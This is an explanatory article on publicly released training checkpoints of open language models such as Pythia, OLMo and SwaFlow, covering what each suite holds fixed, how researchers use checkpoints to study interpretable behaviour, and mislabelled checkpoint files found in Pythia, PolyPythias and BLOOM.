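# Public model checkpoints as a tool for studying how interpretable behaviour emerges during pre-training

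## What is a training checkpoint, and what can a series of them show?

A training checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at a known point in training. The weights are the millions to many billions of numbers that determine what a neural network computes, and training adjusts them little by little. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume a run after a hardware failure. Most never release them, but a few developers of open language models publish them alongside the finished model. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, compare these copies to see when abilities and internal structures appear, in what order, and why. Most of the examples below come from Pythia, a widely used set of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023.

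### How pre-training works

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the average over many positions of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with no knowledge of language would spread its probability evenly, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss would be ln 50,000, about 10.8. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69.

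A training run starts from random weights, which an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts in steps. In each step, the optimizer takes a batch of text, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and updates all the weights accordingly. A number called the seed determines the run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and it changes over the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual pattern as a warmup, in which the rate climbs linearly from near zero to its peak over the first 1–5% of steps, followed by a decay. The warmup helps because the optimizer relies on running averages of past updates, which start at zero, and one unusually large early value can distort them. The decay may follow a cosine curve over the rest of the run, or the rate may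 stay at its peak for most of training and drop only in the last 10–20% of steps. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), Pythia's rate warms up for 1,430 steps and then follows a cosine decay to a tenth of its peak. A thousand steps near the end of a Pythia run therefore move the weights much less than a thousand steps near the peak.

Many newer models go through mid-training, a later stage of pre-training on a different and usually higher-quality mixture of text, often while the learning rate is falling. If an ability improves suddenly at that point, the new data, the new learning rate, or both could explain it. Pythia has no such stage, since each of its models trained on a single collection of English text, the Pile, throughout.

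### Converting steps to tokens

Published checkpoints are usually labelled by training step, while studies often report how much text a model had seen. Converting between the two is simple for Pythia models because *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used the same batch size for every model: 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. The full 143,000 steps come to about 300 billion tokens.

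| Step | Tokens seen | Share of the run | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 0.0007% | First update |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% | Last of the closely spaced checkpoints |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% | First of the evenly spaced checkpoints |
| 1,430 | 3.00 billion | 1.0% | End of the learning-rate warmup |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% | End of the run |

Other models need more care, because the number of tokens per step differs between them and can change during training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an increase in batch size from 1,024 to 2,048 sequences after step 19,076, so steps before and after that point do not cover the same amount of text.

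### Why early checkpoints lie closer together

Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model at step 0, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward. The first release of the suite lacked the checkpoints up to step 512. When EleutherAI retrained all the models to remove inconsistencies between sizes, it added these checkpoints so that researchers could study the beginning of training and access the random initial weights.

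*Basic facts about language models during training*, a study by the AI safety company Conjecture, used that first release to track the statistics of Pythia's weights and internal activity. Some of the largest changes happened within the first few thousand steps, which only a handful of checkpoints covered because they were saved every 1,000 steps. Later in training, a fixed interval makes more sense. If EleutherAI had kept doubling the step number after step 512, it would have saved only eight more checkpoints, with none between steps 65,536 and 131,072, which is almost half of training. Researchers studying the whole run often use only some of the later checkpoints. For instance, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), a physics-inspired analysis, uses 19 of the 154 checkpoints for one Pythia model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

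The dense early checkpoints all fall inside the warmup, when the learning rate is still rising, so the schedule could be setting the timing of the changes seen there. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested this directly by comparing a run with a 715-step warmup to one with a 1,430-step warmup. Two statistics on the timing of the model's internal features were the same in both runs, to within the spacing of the checkpoints, but the loss at the moment of fastest change was 0.52 lower with the short warmup. The length of the warmup therefore seems to have less effect on when features form than on how well the model predicts text at that moment.

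### What a checkpoint contains and what it lacks

A published checkpoint is usually a file of the model's weights. Researchers can use it to run the model as it was at that training step and examine its internals, but they cannot resume training exactly as before because the file lacks the optimizer's running averages. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* provides full training checkpoints for one of the Pythia models, including the optimizer states and training configuration, separately from the weights-only files that most people download.

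Size is one reason to leave out the optimizer state. For GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model, a copy of the download page on the software index Ecosyste.ms lists 39 gigabytes for the weights alone and 268 gigabytes with optimizer states. All 150 checkpoints from that run would take up about 6 terabytes without optimizer states and about 40 terabytes with them.

An exact restart also requires the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators, and the place in the data. Pythia's data order is unusually easy to recover, because Biderman and colleagues released a tool that reconstructs which text went into each batch. Even so, Pythia Paths, an unsigned 2026 note on the suite, treats exact continuation as unproven until someone replays a single step and gets the same loss and resulting state. Exact continuation matters mainly to researchers who want to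 restart training from a checkpoint with one factor changed, and little to those who only inspect checkpoints.

### Looking inside a checkpoint

Pythia and nearly all other current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. For every token, a transformer holds a hidden state, a vector of numbers that each layer updates: 512 numbers in the smallest model of the original Pythia suite, 5,120 in the largest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update as a sum:

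new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give to each earlier position in the text and copies information from there to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the readout, or unembedding, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token. Because the layers only add to the hidden state, researchers can split the final result into the contributions of individual parts.

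Four tools recur in checkpoint studies:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states. Success shows that the information is present, though the model may make no use of it.
- The logit lens applies the readout to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. It can mislead where earlier layers organise information differently from the last one.
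- Ablation removes or replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head. If the model then fails at a task, the component mattered for that task.
- Circuit analysis looks for a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and uses interventions such as ablation to check the proposed account.

*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) applied the logit lens to Pythia checkpoints. One example used 38 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter model and the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". At step 16 the predictions were close to uniform noise. By step 64 the model had learned which tokens are common. Across 16 prompts, five frequent tokens, including the comma and "the", made up 67% of the top predictions over all layers and positions, a share that fell to 36% by step 512. "Tokyo" became the top answer at step 8,000 but lost that position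 for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. Its probability fell to 3.0% at step 32,000 and was 8.2% at the end of training. It was the top answer at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints.

The finished model shows no sign of this detour. A researcher who looked only at the checkpoint from step 32,000 might well conclude that the model had never learned the fact. This is a single prompt in a very small model, and larger models may retain such facts more reliably. But it shows why the date at which a model "learned" something can depend on which checkpoints one examines.

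### Checkpoint studies before Pythia

Researchers were studying how language models change during training well before Pythia. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez found in 2019 that a model's representations of syntax develop before those of semantics. The MultiBERTs project retrained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with many different seeds and released intermediate checkpoints, so that others could test whether a finding holds beyond one training run. In 2022, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared word learning in language models and children. A word's frequency in the training text largely predicted when the models acquired it, whereas for children its concreteness and length also matter. Yet most work on the training of large models still relied on weights that outsiders could not obtain, as Biderman and colleagues complained when they introduced Pythia.

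### Does a finished model need its history?

The best-known argument for studying checkpoints is Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. She criticises the habit of explaining a structure by looking only at the final model, which she compares to explaining an animal's traits without evolution. People find a pattern in a trained network, such as an attention head that seems to follow grammar, and supply a plausible purpose for it. But the pattern could equally be a leftover that was useful early in training and no longer is, like the tailbone in humans. It could also be a by-product that never had a use, or a support that a later structure needed in order to form. These cases can look the same in the final model.

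A case from image classification supports Saphra's view. Some neurons respond only to a particular class of output, and they once looked like a promising route to understanding networks. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later work found that these neurons harm performance, and how a 2023 study then found that they were remnants of an early phase of training. Saphra gives another example from her own research. Her team had trained text classifiers with different seeds, and the classifiers fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that training could become trapped in one cluster, but the worse cluster might have been only an earlier stage that every model would eventually leave. The final models could not show which explanation was right. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more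 firmly attached to it over time, while some others moved to the better one.

She suggests running the same analysis on several checkpoints to see whether the explanation still makes sense. The untrained model at step 0 is worth including because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, some popular interpretability methods produce plausible-looking results even on random weights, before the model has learned anything.

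Barez and colleagues distinguish two aims that checkpoints can serve. A researcher may want to explain development itself, as Chang and Bergen did when they asked why models learn some words before others, or may use development to understand a particular model. In one study of a small two-layer transformer, researchers tracked a measure of complexity for each attention head throughout training. Heads with similar roles had similar curves, which led the researchers to a previously undescribed circuit for common token sequences. An explanation of development should also hold in other training runs, whereas a clue from one model's history needs to be confirmed only by tests on that model.

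A serious reply to Saphra is that a mechanism's past need not reveal what it does now. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra herself, cite evidence that induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, can turn into heads with a different role in learning from examples. Inferring their function from their origin would then give the wrong answer. An algorithm can also persist while the components that carry it out change. However much researchers know about a head's history, they have to intervene on the finished model to find out what the head does there.

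Saphra grants much of this in her essay for The Gradient. In her view, simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no training history. She also writes, "Causal claims require interventions!" The reply therefore limits her argument more than it refutes it. Ablating a head at the end of training can show that the model depends on it now, but not whether the ability first arose because that head formed. Researchers also needed a series of checkpoints to discover that induction heads change their function.

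## Which model families publish their checkpoints, and what does each hold fixed?

For most open language models, the developer publishes only the final weights. A much smaller group of developers, mainly non-profits, universities and public research institutes, also publishes checkpoints saved during training. These checkpoint suites differ in what stays the same from one model to the next, and this determines which comparisons are fair.

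Before building Pythia, Biderman and colleagues set three requirements for a model suite for scientific research. The models and their data had to be public. Each checkpoint had to be traceable to the exact text the model had been trained on by then, in an order shared by all models. The design also had to stay consistent across sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. No existing suite met all three requirements, and some had few checkpoints. By the team's count, the model with the fewest checkpoints in each suite had 30 in EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo, eight in the multilingual BLOOM and two in Meta's OPT.

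### Pythia: the same text in the same order

The original Pythia suite has 16 models, with two versions of each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All models of the same version were trained on the same text in the same order and with the same batch size, so step 20,000 marks the same point in the text for each of them. To keep the batch size the same, EleutherAI trained the models under 1 billion parameters with batches four to eight times the usual size for such small models, and found that they still trained without problems.

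The peak learning rate does change with size, falling from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the two largest. The models' proportions also vary. The 1B model has 16 layers with 8 attention heads each, while the smaller 410M model has 24 layers with 16 heads each. EleutherAI trained the 1B model in bfloat16 and the others in float16. Both are 16-bit number formats, but bfloat16 covers a wider range of values with less precision. A result that appears only in the 1B model could therefore come from its shape or number format rather than its size.

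The models' stated sizes can also mislead. Only 19 million of the smallest model's 70 million parameters lie outside the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters outside these matrices when measuring model size in most analyses.

One version was trained on the Pile as it is, and the other on a copy from which EleutherAI removed near-duplicate documents, shrinking the corpus from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion. Since both versions trained for 300 billion tokens, the deduplicated models went through their corpus about one and a half times. A difference between the versions may therefore come from removing duplicates or from training on the remaining text again. The team found no clear benefit from deduplication on standard language tasks.

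### PolyPythias: the same recipe with new seeds

Each original Pythia model comes from a single training run, so it cannot show how much of its training history was due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). The 14M and 31M models are later additions to Pythia. The new runs keep the original suite's code, settings and 154-checkpoint schedule, and together they provide about 7,000 new checkpoints. Including the existing run, researchers can compare ten runs at each size.

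A new seed changes the initial weights and the data at once. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so each seed changes the order of the data and also produces sequences that occur in no other run. The team released the shuffled, tokenised text for every seed, so researchers can look up the text used in each run.

Earlier repeated runs were narrower. MultiBERTs covers 25 runs of BERT, but only five have intermediate checkpoints, with 28 each. In 2021 Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues released ten runs of GPT-2 at two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each. A 2024 project trained ten 7B models from different seeds on 210 billion tokens but did not publish the checkpoints. Nobody has released a set of repeated runs at 7B comparable to PolyPythias.

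### OLMo 2 and OLMo 3: modern training in stages

Pythia's models are small and weak by current standards, and they trained on one corpus throughout. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, follow current training practice more closely. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, the model card for the smallest OLMo 2 model, lists four sizes. The 1B and 7B models trained on 4 trillion tokens in the main stage, the 13B model on 5 trillion and the 32B model on 6 trillion. Mid-training then adds 50 billion to 600 billion tokens of selected text.

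Step numbers are not comparable across these sizes because the number of tokens per step differs. Ai2's *OLMo*, the documentation of the training code, gives the final step and token count of the main stage for three of the models. Dividing tokens by steps gives about 2.1 million tokens per step for the 1B model, 4.2 million for the 7B and 8.4 million for the 13B. By step 100,000, the three models had therefore trained on about 210, 420 and 840 billion tokens. The 1B model matches Pythia's tokens per step.

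*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) reports 267 published checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B. That is more than Pythia has, but they are spread over a training run 13 times as long. According to Ai2's documentation, there is a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, but the main download page for the 1B model has them only every 10,000 steps early in training. If that spacing holds throughout, 192 of the 267 come from the main stage and 25 from each of three mid-training runs.

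This is a serious gap for studies of early training. Between step 0 and step 10,000 (21 billion tokens), a Pythia model has 21 checkpoints, while OLMo 2 1B has only the two endpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues note that several known circuits form in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens, a period that falls entirely between OLMo 2 1B's two checkpoints.

Ai2 later filled the gap with a second run, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which starts from the same initial weights and has checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. Ai2 warns that the rerun is not identical to the original, because training at this scale is not fully deterministic. Small differences in the order of arithmetic on the hardware can add up. Both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so researchers can measure how far the runs had diverged by each of those steps.

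Unlike Pythia, the 1B and 7B models each have three mid-training runs that start from the same checkpoint and use the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. Ai2 calls these runs ingredients, and researchers can compare them to study how data order affects a model late in training. The 13B model has three such runs on 100 billion tokens and a fourth on 300 billion.

Ai2 made the final 7B and 13B models by averaging the weights of their ingredients. The final models are therefore not the last point of any run, and a change between the last mid-training checkpoint and the final model may come from the averaging. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) handles this by following a single ingredient for each size. Ai2 did not use averaging for the 1B model. Ashoff and Rodu say that it did, but Ai2 states that the final model is ingredient 3 and that the other two ingredients were exploratory.

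OLMo 3 comes in two sizes, 7B and 32B, and has three training stages. Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* lists 5.93 trillion tokens of main training, then 100 billion of mid-training on a mixture rich in code, mathematics and questions with answers, and a final 50 billion to train the model to handle long documents. Ai2 did not average weights for the 7B, so its checkpoints form a continuous sequence from random weights to the finished base model. For the 32B, Ai2 averaged weights twice, once before the long-document stage and once at the end.

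OLMo 2's checkpoint names include the number of tokens, while OLMo 3's give only the stage and the step, and the step count restarts with each stage. The steps that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists for OLMo 3 7B run to 1,413,814 in the first stage, about 47,600 in the second and 11,921 in the third. Dividing Ai2's token counts by these steps gives about 4.2 million tokens per step in the first and third stages but 2.1 million in the second. A graph plotted by step would therefore show the second stage, mid-training, as twice as long relative to the other stages as a graph plotted by tokens.

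### Suites that vary the data

LLM360, a project for fully open models, released two 7B models: Amber, trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) included both in a study of four model families to examine the effect of data within one family. The two models also differ in architecture and training settings, so comparing them does not fully isolate that effect. Amber's 360 checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart, each matched to a published portion of the data. LLM360 has also released checkpoints of the 65B K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

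DataDecide, which Ai2 released in 2025, isolates the effect of the data far better. Ai2 trained models of up to 1B parameters on 25 different corpora, with one recipe and three seeds, for up to 100 billion tokens. Researchers can therefore check whether the difference between two corpora is larger than the difference between two seeds. Ai2 designed the suite to test whether small experiments predict which corpus is best for a larger model, but its checkpoints are equally useful for testing whether an ability appears earlier on one corpus than on another.

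### SwaFlow: checkpoints that can resume training

*SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, November 2026) released a suite with the most complete training record of any described here. Its main models are flow language models, which learn to recover text from noise instead of predicting the next token. SwaFlow represents each token as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, shifts it towards a random point, and trains the network to identify the original token. These models come in four sizes, from 150M to 3B parameters. At the three smaller sizes, the team also trained ordinary next-token models, which it calls twins, on the same data in the same order.

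The release has 386 checkpoints, 150 of them from the twins. Each one includes the optimizer state and the position in the training data, so training can resume from it. A tool lists the source documents used at any training step. To test the tool, the team traced 170 sequences from eight points in training back to their source documents. In every case, the documents produced exactly the tokens the model was trained on.

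The suite also holds the learning rate constant after a warmup of 2,000 steps, so later checkpoints of one model differ only in how much text the model has read. A researcher can start a new run from any of them without imitating part of a decay schedule. The team chose this deliberately, accepting somewhat worse performance from the final models.

SwaFlow's checkpoints are mostly 40 billion tokens apart, so the first comes long after the early changes that Pythia captures. The checkpoints also omit the random-number generator's state, so a resumed flow model reads the same text as the original run but receives different noise.

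### Other releases up to December 2026

Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, is the largest recent model with a comparable release. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens and released with intermediate checkpoints and scripts that rebuild the training data. The developers tested it in 94 languages beyond the usual ones, which makes it one of the few options for studying how a model learns many languages at once. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds images and reasoning but offers only "major intermediate checkpoints", and downloading them requires agreeing to a use policy.

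BLOOM, an earlier multilingual model family from the BigScience collaboration, ranges from 560M to 176B parameters but has few checkpoints. Its corpus was not yet public when EleutherAI began training Pythia, which is one reason Pythia is English-only.

Some releases provide a checkpoint for each major stage of training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from the chip company AMD, does this for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. Such checkpoints can show what mid-training changed overall, but not when during that stage the changes happened. SmolLM3, a 3B model from the company Hugging Face, has checkpoints roughly every 94 billion tokens throughout its 11 trillion tokens of training. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, changed the data mixture and training schedule of its 8B model several times within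 one run. The project documents these changes publicly, but having several in the same run makes it hard to attribute a new ability to any one of them.

Individual studies also publish small suites. *Learning to Read Out*, which tested warmup length (see the previous section), comes with the checkpoints of its 31M-parameter runs. The models are tiny, but the runs vary one part of the training recipe at a time, which none of the large suites does.

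### The main suites compared

In this table, "unclear" marks items that the developers' main descriptions do not settle. M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion.

| Suite | Sizes | Tokens in main training | Checkpoints | Data | Data order | Optimizer states | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M–12B, two corpora | 300B | 154 per model, every 2.1B tokens and closer at the start | Yes | Yes | For the 1B model | 1 |
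| PolyPythias | 14M–410M | 300B | 154 per run, spaced as in Pythia | Yes | Yes, for each seed | Unclear | 9 new, 10 in all |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4T–6T | 267 for the 1B, early ones 21B tokens apart | Yes | Must be rebuilt from the training settings | Unclear, but Ai2 provides scripts for continuing training | 1, with several mid-training runs |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.5T–5.9T | All saved ones, as close as 1,000 steps | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | 1 |
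| Amber | 7B | 1.3T | 360, every 3.5B tokens | Yes | Yes, in 360 portions | Unclear | 1 |
| DataDecide | Up to 1B, 25 corpora | Up to 100B | Throughout each run | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | 3 |
| SwaFlow | 150M–3B, twins up to 1B | 2T, 3B model longer | 386 in all, mostly every 40B tokens | Yes | Yes, down to source documents | Yes | 1 |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15T for the 70B | Number and spacing unclear | Scripts to rebuild it | Unclear | Unclear | 1 |

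### What each missing item rules out

**Training data.** Without the corpus, a researcher can tell when a change happened during training but cannot look for its source in the text. Even testing a simple explanation, such as that a model learns common words first, requires word counts from its training text. The data release described in *Olmo 3* (2025) is unusually complete. It includes both the tokens that the models trained on and the larger pools from which Ai2 selected them (9 trillion tokens for the main stage alone), so others can also study what Ai2 left out.

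A researcher who has the training corpus but not its order can't tell what the model had read by a given checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues needed the order to test whether a passage's position in training affects how likely the model is to memorise it, and found that it does not. They also used it to study gender bias, retraining the last 7% and the last 21% of a run with most masculine pronouns in that stretch of text changed to feminine ones, which reduced measured bias. Ai2 published files that list the order for its first OLMo models. For OLMo 2, it links the data files and training settings, and a researcher has to work out the order from those.

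Restarting a run without its saved optimizer state, which includes running averages, causes a disturbance that the original run didn't have. If a researcher also changes the data at the restart, this disturbance mixes with the effect of the new data. A control run that restarts the same way on unchanged data largely separates the two. Ai2's *OLMo-core* includes a script for continuing OLMo 2 32B from a published checkpoint with a falling learning rate. Even a complete saved state may not reproduce the original run exactly, as Ai2's rerun of the 1B model shows.

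Researchers using a checkpoint suite can only tell that a change happened between two of its checkpoints. If an ability is already present at SwaFlow's first checkpoint, it could have formed at any point in the first 40 billion tokens.

**Repeated seeds.** With only one training run per model size, a researcher cannot tell whether a difference between two sizes is due to size or to the random seed. More checkpoints from the same run don't help.

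### Why do most developers publish only the final weights?

Developers who withhold their checkpoints seldom explain why. The clearest related statement is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons for leaving out details of the closed model's data and training method. OpenAI was not discussing checkpoints, but the argument from competition applies to them too, because a series of checkpoints, especially with the data, would show rivals how a model responded to each change in its training.

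There are other obvious obstacles, though developers have rarely cited them. One is size, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and 154 checkpoints would fill about 300 terabytes even without optimizer states. Another is the data, which a developer may have no right to redistribute or may not wish to describe. Biderman and colleagues had to extract memorised text from Jurassic-1 to discover that AI21 had trained it on the Pile, which they then confirmed in private. The developers of Apertus filtered their data to comply with licences and European law, which made an open release easier.

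Making checkpoints comparable can also reduce performance. The Pythia team used the same design choices at every size, even where it expected them to hurt the smaller models, and SwaFlow was trained without the usual learning-rate decay. A company that wants the best finished model has little reason to do either. Developers who do publish checkpoints usually state research as a goal. Ai2, for example, describes OLMo as a series designed "to enable the science of language models".

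### Which suite fits which question?

- **When do structures form early in training?** Pythia is the best starting point, because no other large suite covers the first few billion tokens so closely. The rerun of OLMo 2 1B offers a check in a newer model, at intervals of 2.1 billion tokens.
- **Does model size matter?** Pythia again, with caution about the 1B model. SwaFlow's twins allow a second test at three sizes, though only after 40 billion tokens.
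- **Would the result hold in another run?** PolyPythias, for models of up to 410M parameters.
- **How do harder abilities develop, such as multi-step arithmetic?** OLMo 2 or OLMo 3, whose models are strong enough to acquire them.
- **What does mid-training change?** OLMo 3 7B, because no averaging interrupts its history. The parallel mid-training runs of OLMo 2 show how much depends on the order of the data.
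- **What does the choice of corpus change?** DataDecide. The two versions of Pythia answer the narrower question of what deduplication does.
- **What did a particular passage teach the model?** Pythia or SwaFlow, since both let researchers look up exactly what a model read at each step.
- **What happens if training continues differently from some point?** SwaFlow, or the Pythia 1B checkpoints with optimizer states.

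Capable models with many seeds are hard to find. Liu and colleagues left out Pythia models below 410M because those models performed too poorly on the tasks they studied, and 410M is the largest size in PolyPythias. Most PolyPythias models, which have ten runs per size, are therefore too weak for such tasks, and most models that can do them come with only one run.

Many studies therefore use one suite for the main analysis and another as a check. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares language models with recordings of human brain activity. It mainly uses ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, chosen as the best model under 10B parameters with enough checkpoints. It then repeats the analysis on two Pythia models to see whether the result is specific to OLMo.

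## Do the published files match their labels?

Researchers have found that some files in Pythia, PolyPythias and BLOOM do not match their labels. People who study checkpoints assume that a file labelled "step 4,000" holds the named model's weights at that step. Mismatches are easy to miss because the wrong file has a normal size and loads without an error.

### Copied files in Pythia-2.8B and BLOOM

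The worst-affected model is Pythia-2.8B. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, compared five generations of repositories that hold it. The first two come from an early release of Pythia and had no noticeable fault. In the third, every file was a copy of the early release's final model, whatever its step label. In the fourth, the files for the model trained on the standard Pile were all the same, and almost identical to the final checkpoint of the model trained on the deduplicated Pile. Their cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The early release's standard and deduplicated models, which come from separate runs, have a similarity below 0.5.

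The fifth generation, pythia-2.8b, is labelled as the standard model and comes in several file formats with different faults. The single-file versions contain the same weights at every step. The version split into several files changes from step to step, but its weights at each step are those of the deduplicated model. Depending on which format the software loads, a researcher sees either a model that never changes during training or the wrong model learning normally. EleutherAI's upload history for the model shows that an automatic conversion tool added one of the single-file versions later, so formats in one repository can have separate origins, but this does not prove that the tool caused the fault.

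Xun (2026) ran into the same problem in *Lagged Coupling*, a study of linear probes across Pythia. Xun accepted a model only if its checkpoint files all had different contents, and the 2.8B files failed this check. Xun discarded the affected records and switched to a sound version. The paper also cites a March 2026 report on EleutherAI's issue tracker, whose title gives the range of identical files as step 0 to step 6,300. That range cannot be exact, because Pythia has no checkpoint at step 6,300. Li found the copying throughout the series and reports that EleutherAI is now repairing the files.

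BLOOM seems to have a similar problem. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) used checkpoints from BLOOM and SmolLM3 to study how languages come to share representations. It reportedly dropped 10 of 40 BLOOM checkpoints because they were byte-identical to others. BLOOM has so few checkpoints per model that each one dropped leaves a wide gap in the training record.

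Copied files can produce false plateaus. Suppose a model answers 20%, 30% and 40% of questions correctly at three successive checkpoints. If the second file is a copy of the first, a researcher will measure 20%, 20% and 40%. Steady improvement then looks like a pause followed by a jump, and a researcher who dates the ability's onset to the first score above 25% will place it one checkpoint too late. If every file is a copy of the final model, the ability will seem to have formed before the first checkpoint. Testing the step 0 file exposes this error, because the supposedly untrained model will already predict text well.

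### Which data did Pythia-2.8B train on?

Researchers had doubts about this model before the copies were discovered. Pietro Lesci and colleagues left it out of a 2024 study of memorisation because its checkpoints might not match the published data order. Li investigated a related suspicion that the deduplicated 2.8B model had been trained on the standard Pile.

To test which corpus the published model was trained on, Li restarted training from the published step-0 weights, once on the standard Pile and once on the deduplicated Pile, and measured how close the results came to the published checkpoints. Training on the standard Pile came closer in every comparison. In the best comparison, the distance between the weights was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated Pile. As a control, Li repeated the test on the deduplicated 70M model, whose label nobody had questioned. Training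 on the deduplicated Pile came closer for that model, with a distance of 113 at step 1,000, compared with 122 for the standard Pile.

The gap at 2.8B is small, and none of Li's runs reproduced the original exactly. Li had far fewer GPUs than EleutherAI and had to process each batch in several passes, which changes the rounding errors in the sums. Cutting the passes from 16 to 8 reduced the distance from the original by more than switching corpora did. But Li compared the two corpora under the same conditions each time, so this does not explain why the standard Pile always came closer. Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", which seems fair.

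If Li is right, both 2.8B models were trained on the same corpus, so comparing them cannot show the effect of deduplication. The suite's seven other pairs can still be used for that comparison. The mislabelling would be a bigger problem for anyone looking up which passages the 2.8B model labelled deduplicated had been trained on by a given step, because every lookup would use the wrong corpus.

### A stray checkpoint in Pythia-1B

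A single file can also be wrong in an otherwise correct series. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* reports that the Pythia-1B file for step 116,000 comes from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, but the weights in the step 116,000 file are not on the same training path. The file has been wrong since it was first uploaded, so there is no earlier correct version.

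One bad file spoils more than one measurement if a method compares neighbouring checkpoints. In this study, the researchers predicted changes in the weights from the five preceding intervals. When they predicted five checkpoints ahead, the bad file affected 7 of the 123 measurement points, and they excluded those 7.

In a study of abilities, the same file could make a model appear to forget something suddenly and then recover it. Some losses are real, such as when the 70M model lost "Tokyo" as its top answer for much of training. But a dip at exactly one checkpoint is a reason to inspect the file before trying to explain the dip.

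### Mislabelled seeds in PolyPythias

Besides its 45 main runs, PolyPythias includes six 160M-parameter models meant to separate the two effects of a random seed. Three "weight-seed" models are meant to differ from Pythia-160M only in their initial weights, and three "data-seed" models only in data order. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the weight-seed models started training from the same initial weights as Pythia-160M.

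The error is hard to see because the step-0 files contain different random weights. By step 1, though, the files contain exact copies of Pythia-160M's weights. The team looked more closely at the start of training because the models behaved less like Pythia-160M than expected in its experiments on passing preferences between models.

The first visible update, between steps 1 and 2, had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with Pythia-160M's. With the same weights and data, the similarity should have been close to 1. The likely cause is the running averages kept by the optimizer, Adam. The learning rate was zero at the first step, so the weights did not move, but Adam still recorded a gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. If the training software calculated that gradient from the step-0 weights and then reset the weights but not Adam's averages, the next update would depend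 partly on the discarded weights.

Tang and colleagues tested this explanation on one small group of parameters whose gradient they could calculate exactly. Their predicted update matched the real one with a cosine similarity of 0.997 in all three models. The weight-seed models are therefore slightly perturbed reruns of Pythia-160M, although by the end of training they were about as far from it as the data-seed models.

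The data-seed models share Pythia-160M's initial weights and have different data orders, as intended. Their data orders should also match those of the main runs with the same seed numbers, but they don't. Data-seed 1 and main run 1 therefore differ in both initial weights and data order. The three main 160M runs that the team checked have their own initial weights.

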